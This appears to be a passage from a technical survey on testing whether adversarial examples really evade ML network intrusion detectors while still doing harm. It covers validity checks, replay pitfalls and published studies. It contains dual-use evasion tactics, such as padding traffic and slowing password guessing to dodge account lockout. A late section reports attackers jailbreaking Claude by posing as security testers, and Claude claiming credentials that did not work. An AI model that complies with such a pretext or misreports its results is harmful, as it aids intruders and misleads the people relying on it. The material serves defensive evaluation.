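Modified packets and programs produce consistent features, but they may no longer do any harm. A slowed flood can leave a server running normally, and a service can reject a padded login attempt without processing it. Before counting an example the model missed as an evasion, the evaluator has to check that it is still an attack of the type given by its label.

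### Seven checks

These checks run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so an evaluator can discard many bad examples before setting up a target machine:

| Check | Pass criterion | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legal values | Every value has the right type and range | A flow with 10.4 packets |
| Consistent features | Recomputed means and rates match the counts and durations | 10 packets, 4,000 bytes and a mean of 460 |
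| Real traffic | A capture exists, and the model classes the features computed from it as benign | The rebuilt traffic has a higher byte rate, and the model detects it |
| Acceptance by the receiver | The target processes the messages that carry the attack | The login service drops a padded message |
| Harmful effect | An outcome chosen in advance occurs on the target | The server keeps answering its users during a flood |
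| Taxonomy label | The modified procedure still fits the technique's definition | Guesses against one account become guesses against 600 |
| Bearable cost | Time, traffic and machines stay within the threat model | Stolen documents arrive after the 48-hour deadline |

An example made by changing real traffic should pass the first two checks automatically, unless the feature software has a fault. An edited feature vector has to pass all seven. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly say that evaluators can verify that an attack made in problem space keeps its malicious logic, whereas an attack made in feature space needs additional verification.

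The acceptance check applies only to packets that carry the attack. Han and colleagues insert extra packets that the victim is supposed to reject. They require that these packets not weaken the attack, break the connection, or provoke a reply.

Evaluators should write down the pass criteria before they see the model's outputs. Otherwise they may be tempted to relax the definition of harm when an example evades the model but achieves less than the base attack did.

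### Why replaying a capture does not prove success

*NetGuise* (2026) describes a system that disguises traffic from censors. The researchers replayed the disguised flows by sending the recorded packets over a network again, and reported 100% success, with no dropped, retried or truncated packets. They captured the traffic again at the censor's position and ran four classifiers on it. As a control, they sent the undisguised flows through the same network. These had an evasion success rate of only 3.2%, so the network itself was not what fooled the classifiers.

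This is good evidence that the disguised traffic can exist and still evades the classifiers after crossing a network. But the 100% figure is the share of packets delivered, and doesn't measure whether they still carry out the attack when they arrive, which an intruder also needs.

A replayed attack can fail on a live server even if every packet gets there. At the start of each TCP connection, the server chooses a new starting number for its data, and the client's acknowledgements must be based on that number. The acknowledgements in the capture are based on the old number, so the server will almost certainly reject them. Some replay software rewrites the numbers during the replay, but it cannot repair an encrypted session, because the two sides agree on new keys each time. A replayed web form submission may also fail because its one-time token has expired.

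Some replay setups send both sides of the recorded conversation, so the new capture can contain a message accepting a password even though no server took part. If the original attack failed, as the DoS Hulk attack in CICIDS2017 apparently did, a perfect replay reproduces the failure.

Replay works better for attacks that do not depend on the victim's responses, such as some floods, but someone still has to measure the effect on the victim.

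### Running the attack again

For most attacks, the evaluator gets stronger evidence by changing the program that produces the traffic and running it against a live target in an isolated network:

1. Restore the target from a saved copy, and start its normal activity and the software that will measure the attack's effect.
2. Run the base attack. It should succeed, and the model should detect it. If either fails, there is nothing to compare the modified version with.
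3. Restore the target and run the modified attack.
4. Capture the traffic at the point where the detector would see it. Compute the features with the detector's own software and settings, and run the model on them.
5. Test on the target whether the attack had its effect.
6. Repeat the run several times, and count a success only when the evasion and the harmful effect occur in the same run.

The capture point matters because packets do not always leave a computer at their scheduled times. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, used a specialised packet sender because a network card can group packets into bursts and distort the delays between them. The feature software's settings also matter. If the software closes a flow after two minutes of silence, an attack that pauses for ten minutes becomes a series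 of short flows instead of the single long flow that may have been used in the feature-space search.

Combining results from different runs can be misleading. If a modified attack evades the model in eight runs out of ten and does harm in five, it may have done both in as few as three runs or as many as five. Finding the exact number requires checking the record of each run.

Each kind of attack needs its own test of harm, because the amount of traffic sent is weak evidence:

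| Attack | Independent test of success | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | The server's log shows each guess and a login with a password the evaluator planted in the list | Number of guesses sent |
| Flood | A separate client finds that the server no longer answers ordinary requests in time | Bandwidth of the flood |
| Data theft | The file received is identical to the original | Number of bytes sent |
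| Port scan | The scanner's results match the ports the evaluator opened | Number of probes sent |
| Malicious program | The intended change appears on an isolated machine | The program starts without crashing |

Programs need this check as much as network traffic does. In an example from *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), changing one call makes a program read a file instead of writing it, though the program still runs. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) reports that changing a single byte can make a file impossible to run. According to this survey, most attacks on malware detectors still fail to preserve what the malware does, and there are few ways to check whether an attack has preserved it. One is to run the modified file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records its behaviour.

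### Two attacks slowed to seven days

A flood sends 50,000 packets per second to a server for ten minutes. At 500 bytes per packet, the flood carries 200 megabits per second, twice the capacity of the server's 100-megabit connection. The evaluator slows it to 50 packets per second, and the model no longer detects it. The traffic now uses 0.2% of the connection, and a separate client still gets normal responses from the server. Sending all 30 million packets at this rate would take about seven days.

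In a second test, the base attack tries 1,000 passwords on one account at one per second, which takes about 17 minutes. The evaluator slows it to one guess every ten minutes. As in the first test, the slowed attack takes about 10,000 minutes and evades the model. One of the passwords is correct, and the server's log records a successful login with it.

| Check | Slowed flood | Slowed password guessing |
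|---|---|---|
| Legal, consistent and real traffic | Pass | Pass |
| Acceptance by the receiver | Pass | Pass |
| Harmful effect | Fail: the server answers normally | Pass: the attacker logs in |
| Taxonomy label | Fail: the traffic no longer denies anyone service | Pass: still Password Guessing (T1110.001) |
| Bearable cost | Irrelevant, since there is no effect to pay for | Depends on whether the attacker can wait a week |

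The outcomes differ because guesses accumulate and the load from a flood does not. A password the attacker ruled out on Monday is still ruled out on Friday, unless the account's password has changed. A packet adds no further load once the server has dealt with it, so a flood works only while packets arrive faster than the server or its connection can handle them.

*Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* contains a similar case. Increasing the minimum time between packets could make a denial-of-service record look benign, but the attack might then be too slow to overload a server. The record could satisfy every rule about flow features but no longer belong to its attack class.

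A modified example with a low packet rate can still be the same attack, however. Suppose each packet asks the server to open a new connection, and the server reserves a place for each connection for 60 seconds while waiting for an answer. At 50 packets per second, the attacker occupies about 3,000 places. A server with room for only 1,000 would start turning users away, even though its network connection was almost idle. The evaluator therefore has to measure the server's response instead of setting a minimum packet rate.

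It helps to find both the packet rate at which the server begins to fail and the rate at which the model begins to detect the flood. If the server fails above 20,000 packets per second and the model detects anything above 5,000, slowing the flood cannot produce a valid evasion. If the model detects only floods above 30,000, it has a real weakness to floods between 20,000 and 30,000.

The slowed password guessing is a valid attack, but it poses a different threat from the original. The defender has a week to notice it instead of 17 minutes, and the user may change the password in the meantime. But the slow version can succeed where the fast one fails. If the server locks an account after five wrong passwords in 15 minutes, the original attack ends at its fifth guess. The slow one never makes more than two guesses in any 15-minute period.

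A model that sees one flow at a time may be unable to detect slow password guessing, because one failed login every ten minutes looks like a user mistyping a password. Counting failures per account over several days would reveal much more. The slow attack is a different threat, so it needs its own entry under T1110.001.

### The label and the cost

Whether a modified attack counts as "the same" depends on what the evaluator chose to preserve. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that an attacker could evade a detector by creating a completely new malware variant, but this would defeat the purpose of an adversarial attack, which is to make small changes to existing malware. A modified example can therefore be harmful and go undetected but no longer be a test of the base attack.

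To test the label, the evaluator can again have two people label the attack separately, this time without seeing the original label. The description they receive should include what the attack did on the target, because they would have to guess its purpose if they knew only that packets arrived slowly. If the labels differ, the evaluator should recheck the technique's definition and perhaps exclude the example from the results for that technique.

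The definition of success also has to suit the technique. For password guessing, guesses that reach the login service are enough to test whether the model detects attempts, but only a successful login shows that the attacker gained anything.

An example that passes every other check is still invalid if it requires more machines or time than the attacker in the threat model has. An attacker could restore the slowed flood's effect by sending 50 packets per second from each of 1,000 machines. The server would again receive 50,000 per second, and a model that judges each source separately might miss all of them. This example would not be valid if the attacker in the threat model had only one machine. For the password guesser, a 48-hour limit would allow about 288 of the 1,000 guesses. If the correct password were equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the chance of success would be about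 29%.

In *Subverting Network Intrusion Detection*, Teuffenbach and colleagues (2020) sort features into groups, weight each group by how feasible it is to modify, and limit both the number of features changed and the size of the changes. This steers the search for adversarial examples away from features that attackers can hardly influence. But the resulting difficulty score only measures changes in feature space, so an evaluator still has to work out how many hours, bytes or machines the attack would need.

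### What published studies have checked

Merzouk, Cuppens and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection*, asked whether adversarial examples from standard methods could be used in an end-to-end attack on a real network. They checked the examples against several consistency criteria and found that a large proportion were invalid and unlikely to lead to real attacks. Checking consistency rules out records that cannot describe a real flow, but a record that passes may still describe harmless traffic.

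In *Realism versus Performance for Adversarial Examples Against DL-based NIDS*, Alatwi and Morisset (2023) compared ten attack methods on two datasets, WSN-DS from wireless sensor networks and BoT-IoT from connected devices. They used the changes each method made to define a measure of "attack unrealism". Some methods fooled the models well but made unrealistic changes, so ranking attacks by evasion alone can favour methods that an intruder could not use. This measure, too, covers changes to the features, not what an attack does to its victim.

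Alatwi and Morisset's earlier review of 61 studies found no formal criteria for a valid adversarial flow, and listed seven requirements that such criteria should include. Most concern the record, such as keeping values within legal ranges, assigning only one category at a time and keeping related features consistent. One is that the attack must keep its function, but the list includes no way to test this. The review also concluded that studies using generic attack methods had not addressed whether the resulting examples were valid. This is consistent with elShehaby and Matrawy's objection that researchers have not thoroughly tested whether modified attacks still cause harm. The two reviews show that this test is often omitted, but neither gives the percentage of studies that included it.

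Some researchers try to preserve an attack's effect by protecting its "functional" features. *Using EBGAN for Anomaly Intrusion Detection* (2022) assigns such features to each attack category in NSL-KDD. For denial of service, its generator keeps the basic connection features and the time-based features, and changes only the content features and those that describe the destination host's history. This should prevent the generator from reducing a flood of traffic to a small amount. But the host's history summarizes earlier connections, so changing it means changing those connections too. Nor can anyone tell from a table of features whether the modified attack would still make a server fail.

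Even the protection itself needs checking. Alatwi and Morisset report that IDSGAN altered two of the functional features it was supposed to protect.

Their review also describes a study of industrial control systems by Gómez and colleagues, in which the modified traffic reached its destination because the devices along the way could process it. The review concludes that such examples could therefore lead to a successful real-world attack. That is possible, but the evidence shows only that the traffic arrived, not what the receiving equipment did with it.

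Han and colleagues went further. They built test networks from virtual machines and software containers, replayed the original and modified versions of six attacks, and compared three indicators: the final effect, the amount of malicious activity and the time taken. These are their results:

| Attack | Final effect | Malicious activity | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet scan | 8 open devices found both times | 8,500 scans both times | 0.8 → 2.4 seconds |
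| Port scan | 3 open ports found both times | 4,810 scans both times | 6.6 → 26.9 seconds |
| Password guessing | Not measured | 60 guesses both times | 2.8 → 11.3 seconds |
| Fuzzing | Not measured | 5,353 packets with malformed input, unchanged | 3.8 → 2.9 seconds |
| SSDP flood | Not measured | Bandwidth down 39%, to 20 megabits per second | Reflected in bandwidth |
| Distributed denial of service | Not measured | Bandwidth down 36%, from 107 to 68 megabits per second | Reflected in bandwidth |

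The paper's main text says that the effect stayed the same in all six cases, but the researchers measured it in only two. For password guessing, they did not know the server's real password and argued that the same 60 guesses must give the same result. This is a reasonable inference if the server treats fast and slow guesses alike. They could have tested it by planting a known password.

The inference is much weaker for the two floods, because their intensity fell. A flood of 107 megabits per second exceeds the capacity of a 100-megabit connection, while one of 68 leaves room for other users. Han and colleagues note that the loss of bandwidth stayed within their limit on how far an attacker would slow the attack, but that doesn't show that the weaker flood still works.

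Research from 2025 and 2026 still relies on indirect evidence. Liu and colleagues' attack, NetMasquerade, uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward. It changes the delays between packets or inserts extra ones, with at most ten changes per flow. The reward rises when more of the original packets get past the detector, and a penalty discourages changes that weaken the attack. Its success rate averaged 96.65% across 12 attacks and six detectors.

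For floods, the penalty depends on the sending rate. For attacks whose harm comes from their content, such as phishing, the researchers set it to zero because NetMasquerade leaves the content alone. They checked effectiveness mainly on two floods, comparing the distribution of bandwidth before and after modification. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.009 for one and 0.013 for the other. The modified floods were therefore about as intense as the originals, a better result than the large losses Han and colleagues recorded. This supports the claim that the modified floods would still work if the originals did, but measuring the victim's response would test it directly.

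NetMasquerade also learns from the victim's replies, treating a reply as a sign that the traffic passed the detector. A reply is good evidence of delivery, but in a flood it can also be a sign that the server is still working.

Liu and colleagues compared NetMasquerade with Amoeba, a method for getting around censorship. Amoeba had an average success rate of 96% against one of the detectors, but it splits and pads packets, which the receiver has to undo. A user avoiding censorship can arrange this with a cooperating server, but a spammer cannot expect it of the victim's mail server. In some tests, Amoeba also produced packets of illegal sizes. The researchers set aside its practicality to compare how well it evaded detection, so its high score is little evidence that those attacks would have worked.

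*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) lists preserving the malicious effect as the attacker's first objective. Stating this objective in the threat model helps evaluators decide what to measure, but until they measure the effect, they are only assuming that modified examples preserve it.

### Whether a failed example still reveals a weakness

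Researchers disagree about the value of examples that fool a model but could not serve as attacks. In their review, Alatwi and Morisset accept that white-box attacks are unlikely in practice, but argue that these attacks help designers assess a model's resilience. Apruzzese and colleagues are stricter, and consider an evaluation realistic only if the modified sample keeps its malicious logic and avoids triggering other defences.

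In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri and colleagues (2026) changed the features of network flows without enforcing the rules of network protocols. They call the weakness they found a "model-space vulnerability" and do not claim that every change corresponds to traffic someone could send. This lets them report the model's behavior without exaggerating what an intruder could do.

The usefulness of a failed example depends largely on which check it failed. A record that real traffic could not produce shows that the model scores such inputs unreliably. The detector could reject these records before they reach the model, so the immediate danger is small. The record may still point to features worth manipulating in real packets, since Pierazzi and colleagues proved that evasion with real traffic requires a successful change in feature space.

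If an example consists of real but harmless traffic, such as a stream of 50 ordinary packets per second that disturbs nobody, "benign" is a defensible classification. Retraining the model to flag it could cause false alarms on legitimate traffic without adding any protection against floods. An example that fails only the label check can still expose a serious gap, but the evaluator has to record it under another technique. An example that requires more resources than the attacker in the threat model has may be feasible for a different attacker.

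Protecting a model against small feature changes may not protect it against changes to traffic. Liu and colleagues tested NetMasquerade against BARS, a defence that guarantees a stable verdict while the features stay within a certain distance of their original values. NetMasquerade kept a high success rate across eight test datasets, which the researchers attribute mainly to inserted packets and other traffic changes that moved the features beyond that distance. They suggest guaranteeing the verdict against a limited number of inserted packets instead.

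## Whether synthetic examples predict performance against real attackers

The checks in the previous section show that each modified attack is possible, but not that an intruder would bother to make it. A set of examples can predict how a model will perform in use only if it also resembles what attackers do and how often they do it.

Suppose a test contains 1,000 valid examples. A search algorithm optimised the packet timing in 950 of them, and the other 50 use simple padding. The model misses 10% of the optimised examples and 80% of the padded ones, so the evaluator reports that it missed 13.5% overall. If 90% of real attackers use padding and the rest optimise their timing, the model will miss 73% of their attacks. In general:

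expected miss rate = Σ w_k·m_k

Here w_k is the share of real attacks that use change k, and m_k is the share of those attacks that the model misses. An evasion test can estimate m_k, but w_k has to come from observing attackers. Most of the evidence on w_k concerns phishing.

### What phishers did to a commercial detector

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers rely on low-effort guesswork and knowledge of their trade, while researchers concentrate on optimised attacks. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. This is weak evidence, because a report can describe an evasion without using either term.

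Their study of a security company's phishing detector is more informative. The detector combines several image classifiers that look for logos, login forms and visual similarity to known sites. It sends pages it is uncertain about to human analysts. The researchers took 9,174 of these pages from July 2022, limited to the 40 domains that phishers imitated most. Two researchers inspected about half of the pages, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The pages they discarded were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

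These are the tactics they found in the 100 pages. Some pages used more than one:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Altered style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or grids of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
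| Masking | 3 |

None of these tactics requires a gradient, and phishers have used tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

However, the sample contains only pages that made the detector uncertain. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "benign" score and never reached an analyst. The study therefore shows that simple tactics are common and often effective, but it cannot rule out optimised ones. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably tell an optimised page from a lucky guess. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

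They also argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that the calculation may be a small part of the cost. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common signature. He also asks why a defender should prioritize adversarial examples when so many other attacks already get through.

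The model is also rarely an attacker's only obstacle. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past four layers of defence, which look for automation, illegitimate accounts, abnormal activity and, finally, prohibited content. Spammers usually cannot tell which layer blocked them. Intrusion detection can also be layered, and traffic that matches a known signature may never reach the learned model. An evasion rate measured on the model alone can therefore overstate how many attacks would get past the whole system.

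Phishing pages are only a rough guide to network intrusions, because a phisher has to deceive a person as well as a classifier and can look at the altered page before publishing it. In network traffic, the closest equivalents to a blurred logo are probably padding the traffic blindly and sending it more slowly. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also calls blind changes the most practical attacks on network detectors. It repeats the observation by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients, so it does not independently confirm that point.

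### Whether a lack of reports means a lack of attacks

A successful evasion produces no alarm, so the victim has little to investigate or report. Even if the victim later discovers the intrusion, it may remain unclear whether the model missed it because the attacker deliberately changed the attack or because the training data contained no attacks of that kind.

Surveys and interviews suggest public reports are incomplete. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), an interview study, found evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems in use. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that attacks on such systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed practitioners about incidents the media had not covered and concluded that machine-learning incidents were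 less common than other security incidents, but that monitoring them might be worthwhile. All three concern machine learning in general, so they provide little evidence of how often intruders evade network detectors, and fraud need not involve optimisation.

Attackers can also adapt, since harder methods become worth trying if defenders stop the easy ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection about gradients by noting that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best. It assumes this attacker would otherwise follow much the same strategy as its gradient method. If so, the attacker could find some of the same weaknesses without computing gradients, but more slowly. But choosing the best change requires some measure of success, and an intruder who cannot see the detector's verdicts may not have one.

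Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* compares machine-learning security with cryptography, where breaking into a computer is usually easier than breaking the mathematics it runs. The essay concludes that this is no reason to ignore either field. Optimised examples are therefore worth keeping in tests as a warning about what attackers could do next, but they should not dominate a figure meant to predict what attackers will do this year.

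### Documented evasions of working detectors

The clearest documented cases come from researchers and competitions. ATLAS includes one from 2019, in which the security firm Skylight Cyber found that appending text from a video game to malicious files made Cylance's malware detector rate many of them as harmless. The added text did not change what the programs did, so the method resembles the padding and added packets used against network models.

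In another ATLAS case, researchers at Palo Alto Networks built a model that detected network traffic between malware and its operators. They used a published design and data similar to those behind the company's deployed model, then adjusted malicious web requests until their own model missed them. The case shows a plausible way to evade detection, but an outsider would find it harder than the company's researchers did.

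A "realised" maturity grade in ATLAS doesn't establish that anyone has used the technique against an intrusion-detection model, because the grades cover attacks on AI systems of every kind. A sub-technique can also have a different grade from its parent technique. MITRE grades Acquire Public AI Artifacts as realised, but its sub-technique for collecting datasets only as demonstrated.

Researchers have also examined deployed phishing detectors, including Google's phishing page classifier (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2023, *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*). A 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed gives a better idea of the effort needed to evade detection. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change the code, without changing how the pages looked, so that seven detectors each gave every page a phishing probability below 0.1. They could submit as many versions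 as they liked and see the probabilities.

Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The two winners used the fewest queries but may have spent far more time on their attack than the third-placed contestant, who worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners submitted their last entry on day 42, partly because they waited to see how their rivals did. Both the winners and the third-placed contestant relied on detailed knowledge of web pages instead of gradients.

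The competition shows that skilled people can find valid evasions when a detector reveals its scores. It is weaker evidence about intruders who receive no feedback. It also does not show which evasions are common, because its rules rewarded low query counts, and a criminal may care more about finishing quickly.

### Whether unrealistic examples can stand in for realistic ones

Unrealistic examples would still be useful if a model that resisted them also resisted realistic ones. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested a closely related idea by training models on unrealistic examples that take little compute to generate, then measuring whether this protected them against a realistic attack. For comparison, they trained other models on the same number of realistic examples.

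They used three tasks:

- In text classification, the unrealistic attack misspelled important words, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaced words with synonyms.
- In botnet detection, the unrealistic attack was PGD. The realistic attack, FENCE, also followed gradients but kept related traffic features consistent.
- In malware detection, the main unrealistic attack was again PGD. The realistic attack, AIMED, altered Windows programs and ran them in a sandbox to check that they still worked.

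The table gives each model's accuracy on examples from the realistic attack:

| Task and dataset | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, Rotten Tomatoes | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Text, Tweet Offensive | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text, AG News | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
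| Botnet, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Unrealistic examples were therefore slightly effective for text, fully effective for botnets and barely effective for malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues increased the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 without a noticeable gain.

They explain the differences by comparing the directions in which the attacks moved the examples. They measured this with cosine similarity, which Tory and Hasan used to match texts. It averaged between 0.88 and 0.97 for the botnet attacks, so they changed records in nearly the same direction. Both attacks also changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which web servers use for encrypted traffic. Learning to resist one attack therefore helped against the other.

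In the malware task, the average similarity between directions was only 0.39. AIMED also moved programs much further from their starting points and changed features that describe which system functions a program uses. For text, the directions were similar (0.89 and 0.92), but the synonym attack spread its examples over a wider area. Training on misspellings left much of that area uncovered.

In their malware experiments, Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained on examples from MoEvA2, an attack that obeyed all their feature constraints. Accuracy against AIMED was 75.8%, slightly lower than with ordinary training. The MoEvA2 examples were possible under those constraints but not representative of the ones AIMED produced by changing real programs.

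The botnet result is less encouraging than it looks. Dyrmishi and colleagues used FENCE as the realistic attack because they knew of no attack on botnet detectors that modified real traffic. Both PGD and FENCE use gradients to edit features, so it is less surprising that training against one protected the model from the other. The paper's text reports improvements of 96% for PGD and 95.3% for FENCE and a robust accuracy of 99.7%, which differ slightly from the figures in its table.

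The Rbot model was also poor at distinguishing unmodified attacks from benign traffic. Its area under the ROC curve was about 0.64, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Such a model can detect 100% of modified attacks by flagging almost everything, and the table does not include the false-positive rates needed to check whether this happened.

Unrealistic examples are attractive mainly because they are faster to generate. PGD needed 0.002 seconds per malware example, while AIMED needed about 45. An evaluator could first make a small number of realistic examples and check whether the unrealistic ones change the same features in the same direction. If they do, as in the botnet task, the unrealistic examples may be a usable substitute. But "realistic" in this study means that an example could exist or still works. None of the examples came from criminals, so even the 95.2% for malware measures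 resistance to AIMED, not to malware authors in general.

### Results on other networks and at later dates

Evaluators usually test a model on traffic from the same network as its training data. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, examined how models perform on traffic from other networks. They compared XGBoost, which combines decision trees, with RoBERTa, a small language model that reads each flow as a line of text. The data came from versions of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 that share one set of features, with equal numbers of benign and malicious flows.

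They also tested evasion by moving each malicious flow part of the way towards the average benign flow:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ

Here μ is the benign average in the training data. At ε = 0.5, a feature lies halfway between its original value and that average. The method uses no gradients and no queries. Some of the rates below follow from the published F1 scores and balanced accuracy:

| Test | XGBoost: detected | XGBoost: false positives | RoBERTa: detected | RoBERTa: false positives |
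|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network (UNSW-NB15) | 99.9% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Trained on UNSW-NB15, tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 87.1% | 27.5% | 87.1% | 77.6% |
| Trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, tested on UNSW-NB15 | 3.9% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Evasion on UNSW-NB15, ε = 0.2 | 45.1% | 0.6% | 94.5% | 0.8% |
| Evasion on UNSW-NB15, ε = 0.5 | 63.2% | 0.6% | 90.3% | 0.8% |
| Evasion on UNSW-NB15, ε = 0.7 | 49.0% | 0.6% | 86.7% | 0.8% |

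Atif and Ali found that RoBERTa and XGBoost performed almost equally well on UNSW-NB15. RoBERTa was much better against evasion, while XGBoost was better when they moved both models to another network. They conclude that neither model is best overall.

XGBoost's advantage on the new network is less certain than it appears in the table. Atif and Ali tried three sets of features, which gave XGBoost F1 scores of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.81 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They kept the third set and used it to compare the two models on the same network. This choice therefore favoured XGBoost, and it depended on labelled attacks from the new network, which an operator would not normally have.

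Neither model would be usable there anyway. On a network with 100,000 benign flows a day, XGBoost's false-positive rate would produce about 27,500 false alarms. RoBERTa's F1 score of 0.66 was slightly below the 0.67 that a program would get by labelling every flow malicious.

The evasion results also have limits. Atif and Ali kept packet counts as whole numbers and left protocols unchanged, but they acknowledge that real traffic might not be able to produce the modified flows. They trained RoBERTa only once per condition, so another run could give different figures. XGBoost also detected more attacks at ε = 0.5 than at 0.2, so larger changes do not always make attacks harder to detect. An attacker who could choose the best ε for each flow would evade detection at least as often as one who used the same ε for every flow.

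The models failed almost completely when Atif and Ali reversed the transfer. Atif and Ali suggest that CSE-CIC-IDS2018 consists mainly of floods and other high-volume attacks, so a model trained on it learns to detect high volume and misses the quieter attacks in UNSW-NB15. They could not check this because they recorded only "benign" or "malicious". Results for each ATT&CK technique would help test the explanation.

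Other studies found similar losses. According to Atif and Ali, Cantone and colleagues saw near-perfect results collapse when they moved four classifiers between four datasets. In a study by Bui, Boffa and colleagues, a language model's accuracy fell from 98% to 79% when the test data came from a later period with new attacks, even though nobody had modified those attacks to avoid the model. These results show that a defender's knowledge can go out of date, as an attacker's quickly did in the retraining experiment by elShehaby and Matrawy.

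Evasion results also vary between studies. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi found that a random forest stayed stable against adversarial examples built on a neural network. In Alatawi's similar experiment on other data, a random forest's detection rate fell sharply. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi also report that their examples transferred poorly from CICIDS2017 to one day of its 2018 successor. This is reassuring only if the models still detected the unmodified 2018 attacks, because attackers don't need to disguise attacks that a model already misses.

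To predict performance on a particular network, an evaluator therefore needs benign traffic from that network, recorded after the training data. The evaluator should test the model on the unmodified attacks before the modified ones. If the model detects only 4% of the unmodified attacks, its evasion rate describes only that tiny and unusual group.

### Intrusions run by AI agents

AI agents may change which attacks are common, because they reduce the skilled labour an intrusion requires. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code software to attack about 30 organisations. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, including scanning, exploiting weaknesses, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data, while people made a few important decisions.

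The attackers mostly used openly available security tools instead of new malware. They got around the safeguards of Claude, the model they were using, by telling it that it was doing legitimate security testing. But the report does not describe them modifying traffic to fool a victim's intrusion-detection model, so it is not evidence of classifier evasion.

Evaluators could draw some base attacks for a test set from Anthropic's account of attackers using Claude. These could include long sequences that combine several ATT&CK techniques and run common tools against many targets at once. The recordings should also include failed steps, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The timing is harder to reproduce because Anthropic described several requests per second to Claude, and the pace of traffic on the victims' networks may have been quite different.

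One company's account of one campaign is not enough to set the weights w_k for a whole test. Anthropic could observe only attackers who used its service, and it published no traffic recordings from the victims. Until such recordings are available, an evaluator can run an agent in an isolated network and record what it does, but should report the results separately from those for attacks that people have carried out.

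## Scoring and reporting the results

After a test, the evaluator has a record of how the model classified each attack before and after modification, and of which modified attacks are valid. Evasion rates calculated from the same records can differ by a factor of five, depending on which attacks the evaluator counts.

### What to divide by

Suppose a model detects 950 of 1,000 base attacks. The evaluator modifies those 950, and the model misses 400 of the modified versions. Only 200 of the 950 modified attacks are valid, and the model misses 80 of those.

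| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 400 of 950 | 42.1% | How often did modification change the verdict, whether or not the attack still worked? |
| 80 of 950 | 8.4% | How often did this method turn a detected attack into a valid one that the model missed? |
| 80 of 200 | 40% | When a modified attack was valid, how often did the model miss it? |

The 42.1% figure is a poor measure of danger because 320 of the 400 misses were not valid attacks. The 8.4% figure depends as much on the method of generating attacks as on the model. If a better method produced 600 valid attacks and the same model still missed 40% of them, the figure would rise to 25.3%. The 40% figure comes closest to describing the model, but the 200 valid attacks may be unusual. If the validity checks mostly remove large changes, the attacks that pass may be the easiest to detect. An evaluator should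 publish all three figures with their counts.

The 50 attacks that the model missed from the start do not belong in any of these calculations, because they evaded detection without modification. They still matter to the operator, because an attacker who modified only the detected attacks would get 130 of 1,000 past the model, or 13%, including these 50.

Published studies also choose different denominators. In *Extending XReason* (2025), which tests a way to recognise adversarial examples, modifying the records changed the model's verdict on 2,821 of 8,853 (31.86%). Of the 3,058 records the model had originally classed as attacks, 2,044 (66.84%) became "normal". The denominator of the lower figure also includes 5,795 records the model had already classed as normal. *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020) divides by all 50,000 attempts and counts a success only if the example meets its constraints.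 The 8.4% above was calculated in the same way.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) calculates an attack's success rate by dividing by the total number of records, including those the model got wrong before the attack. One of its models had an accuracy of 63.66% on a physics dataset. By this formula, an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of about 36%.

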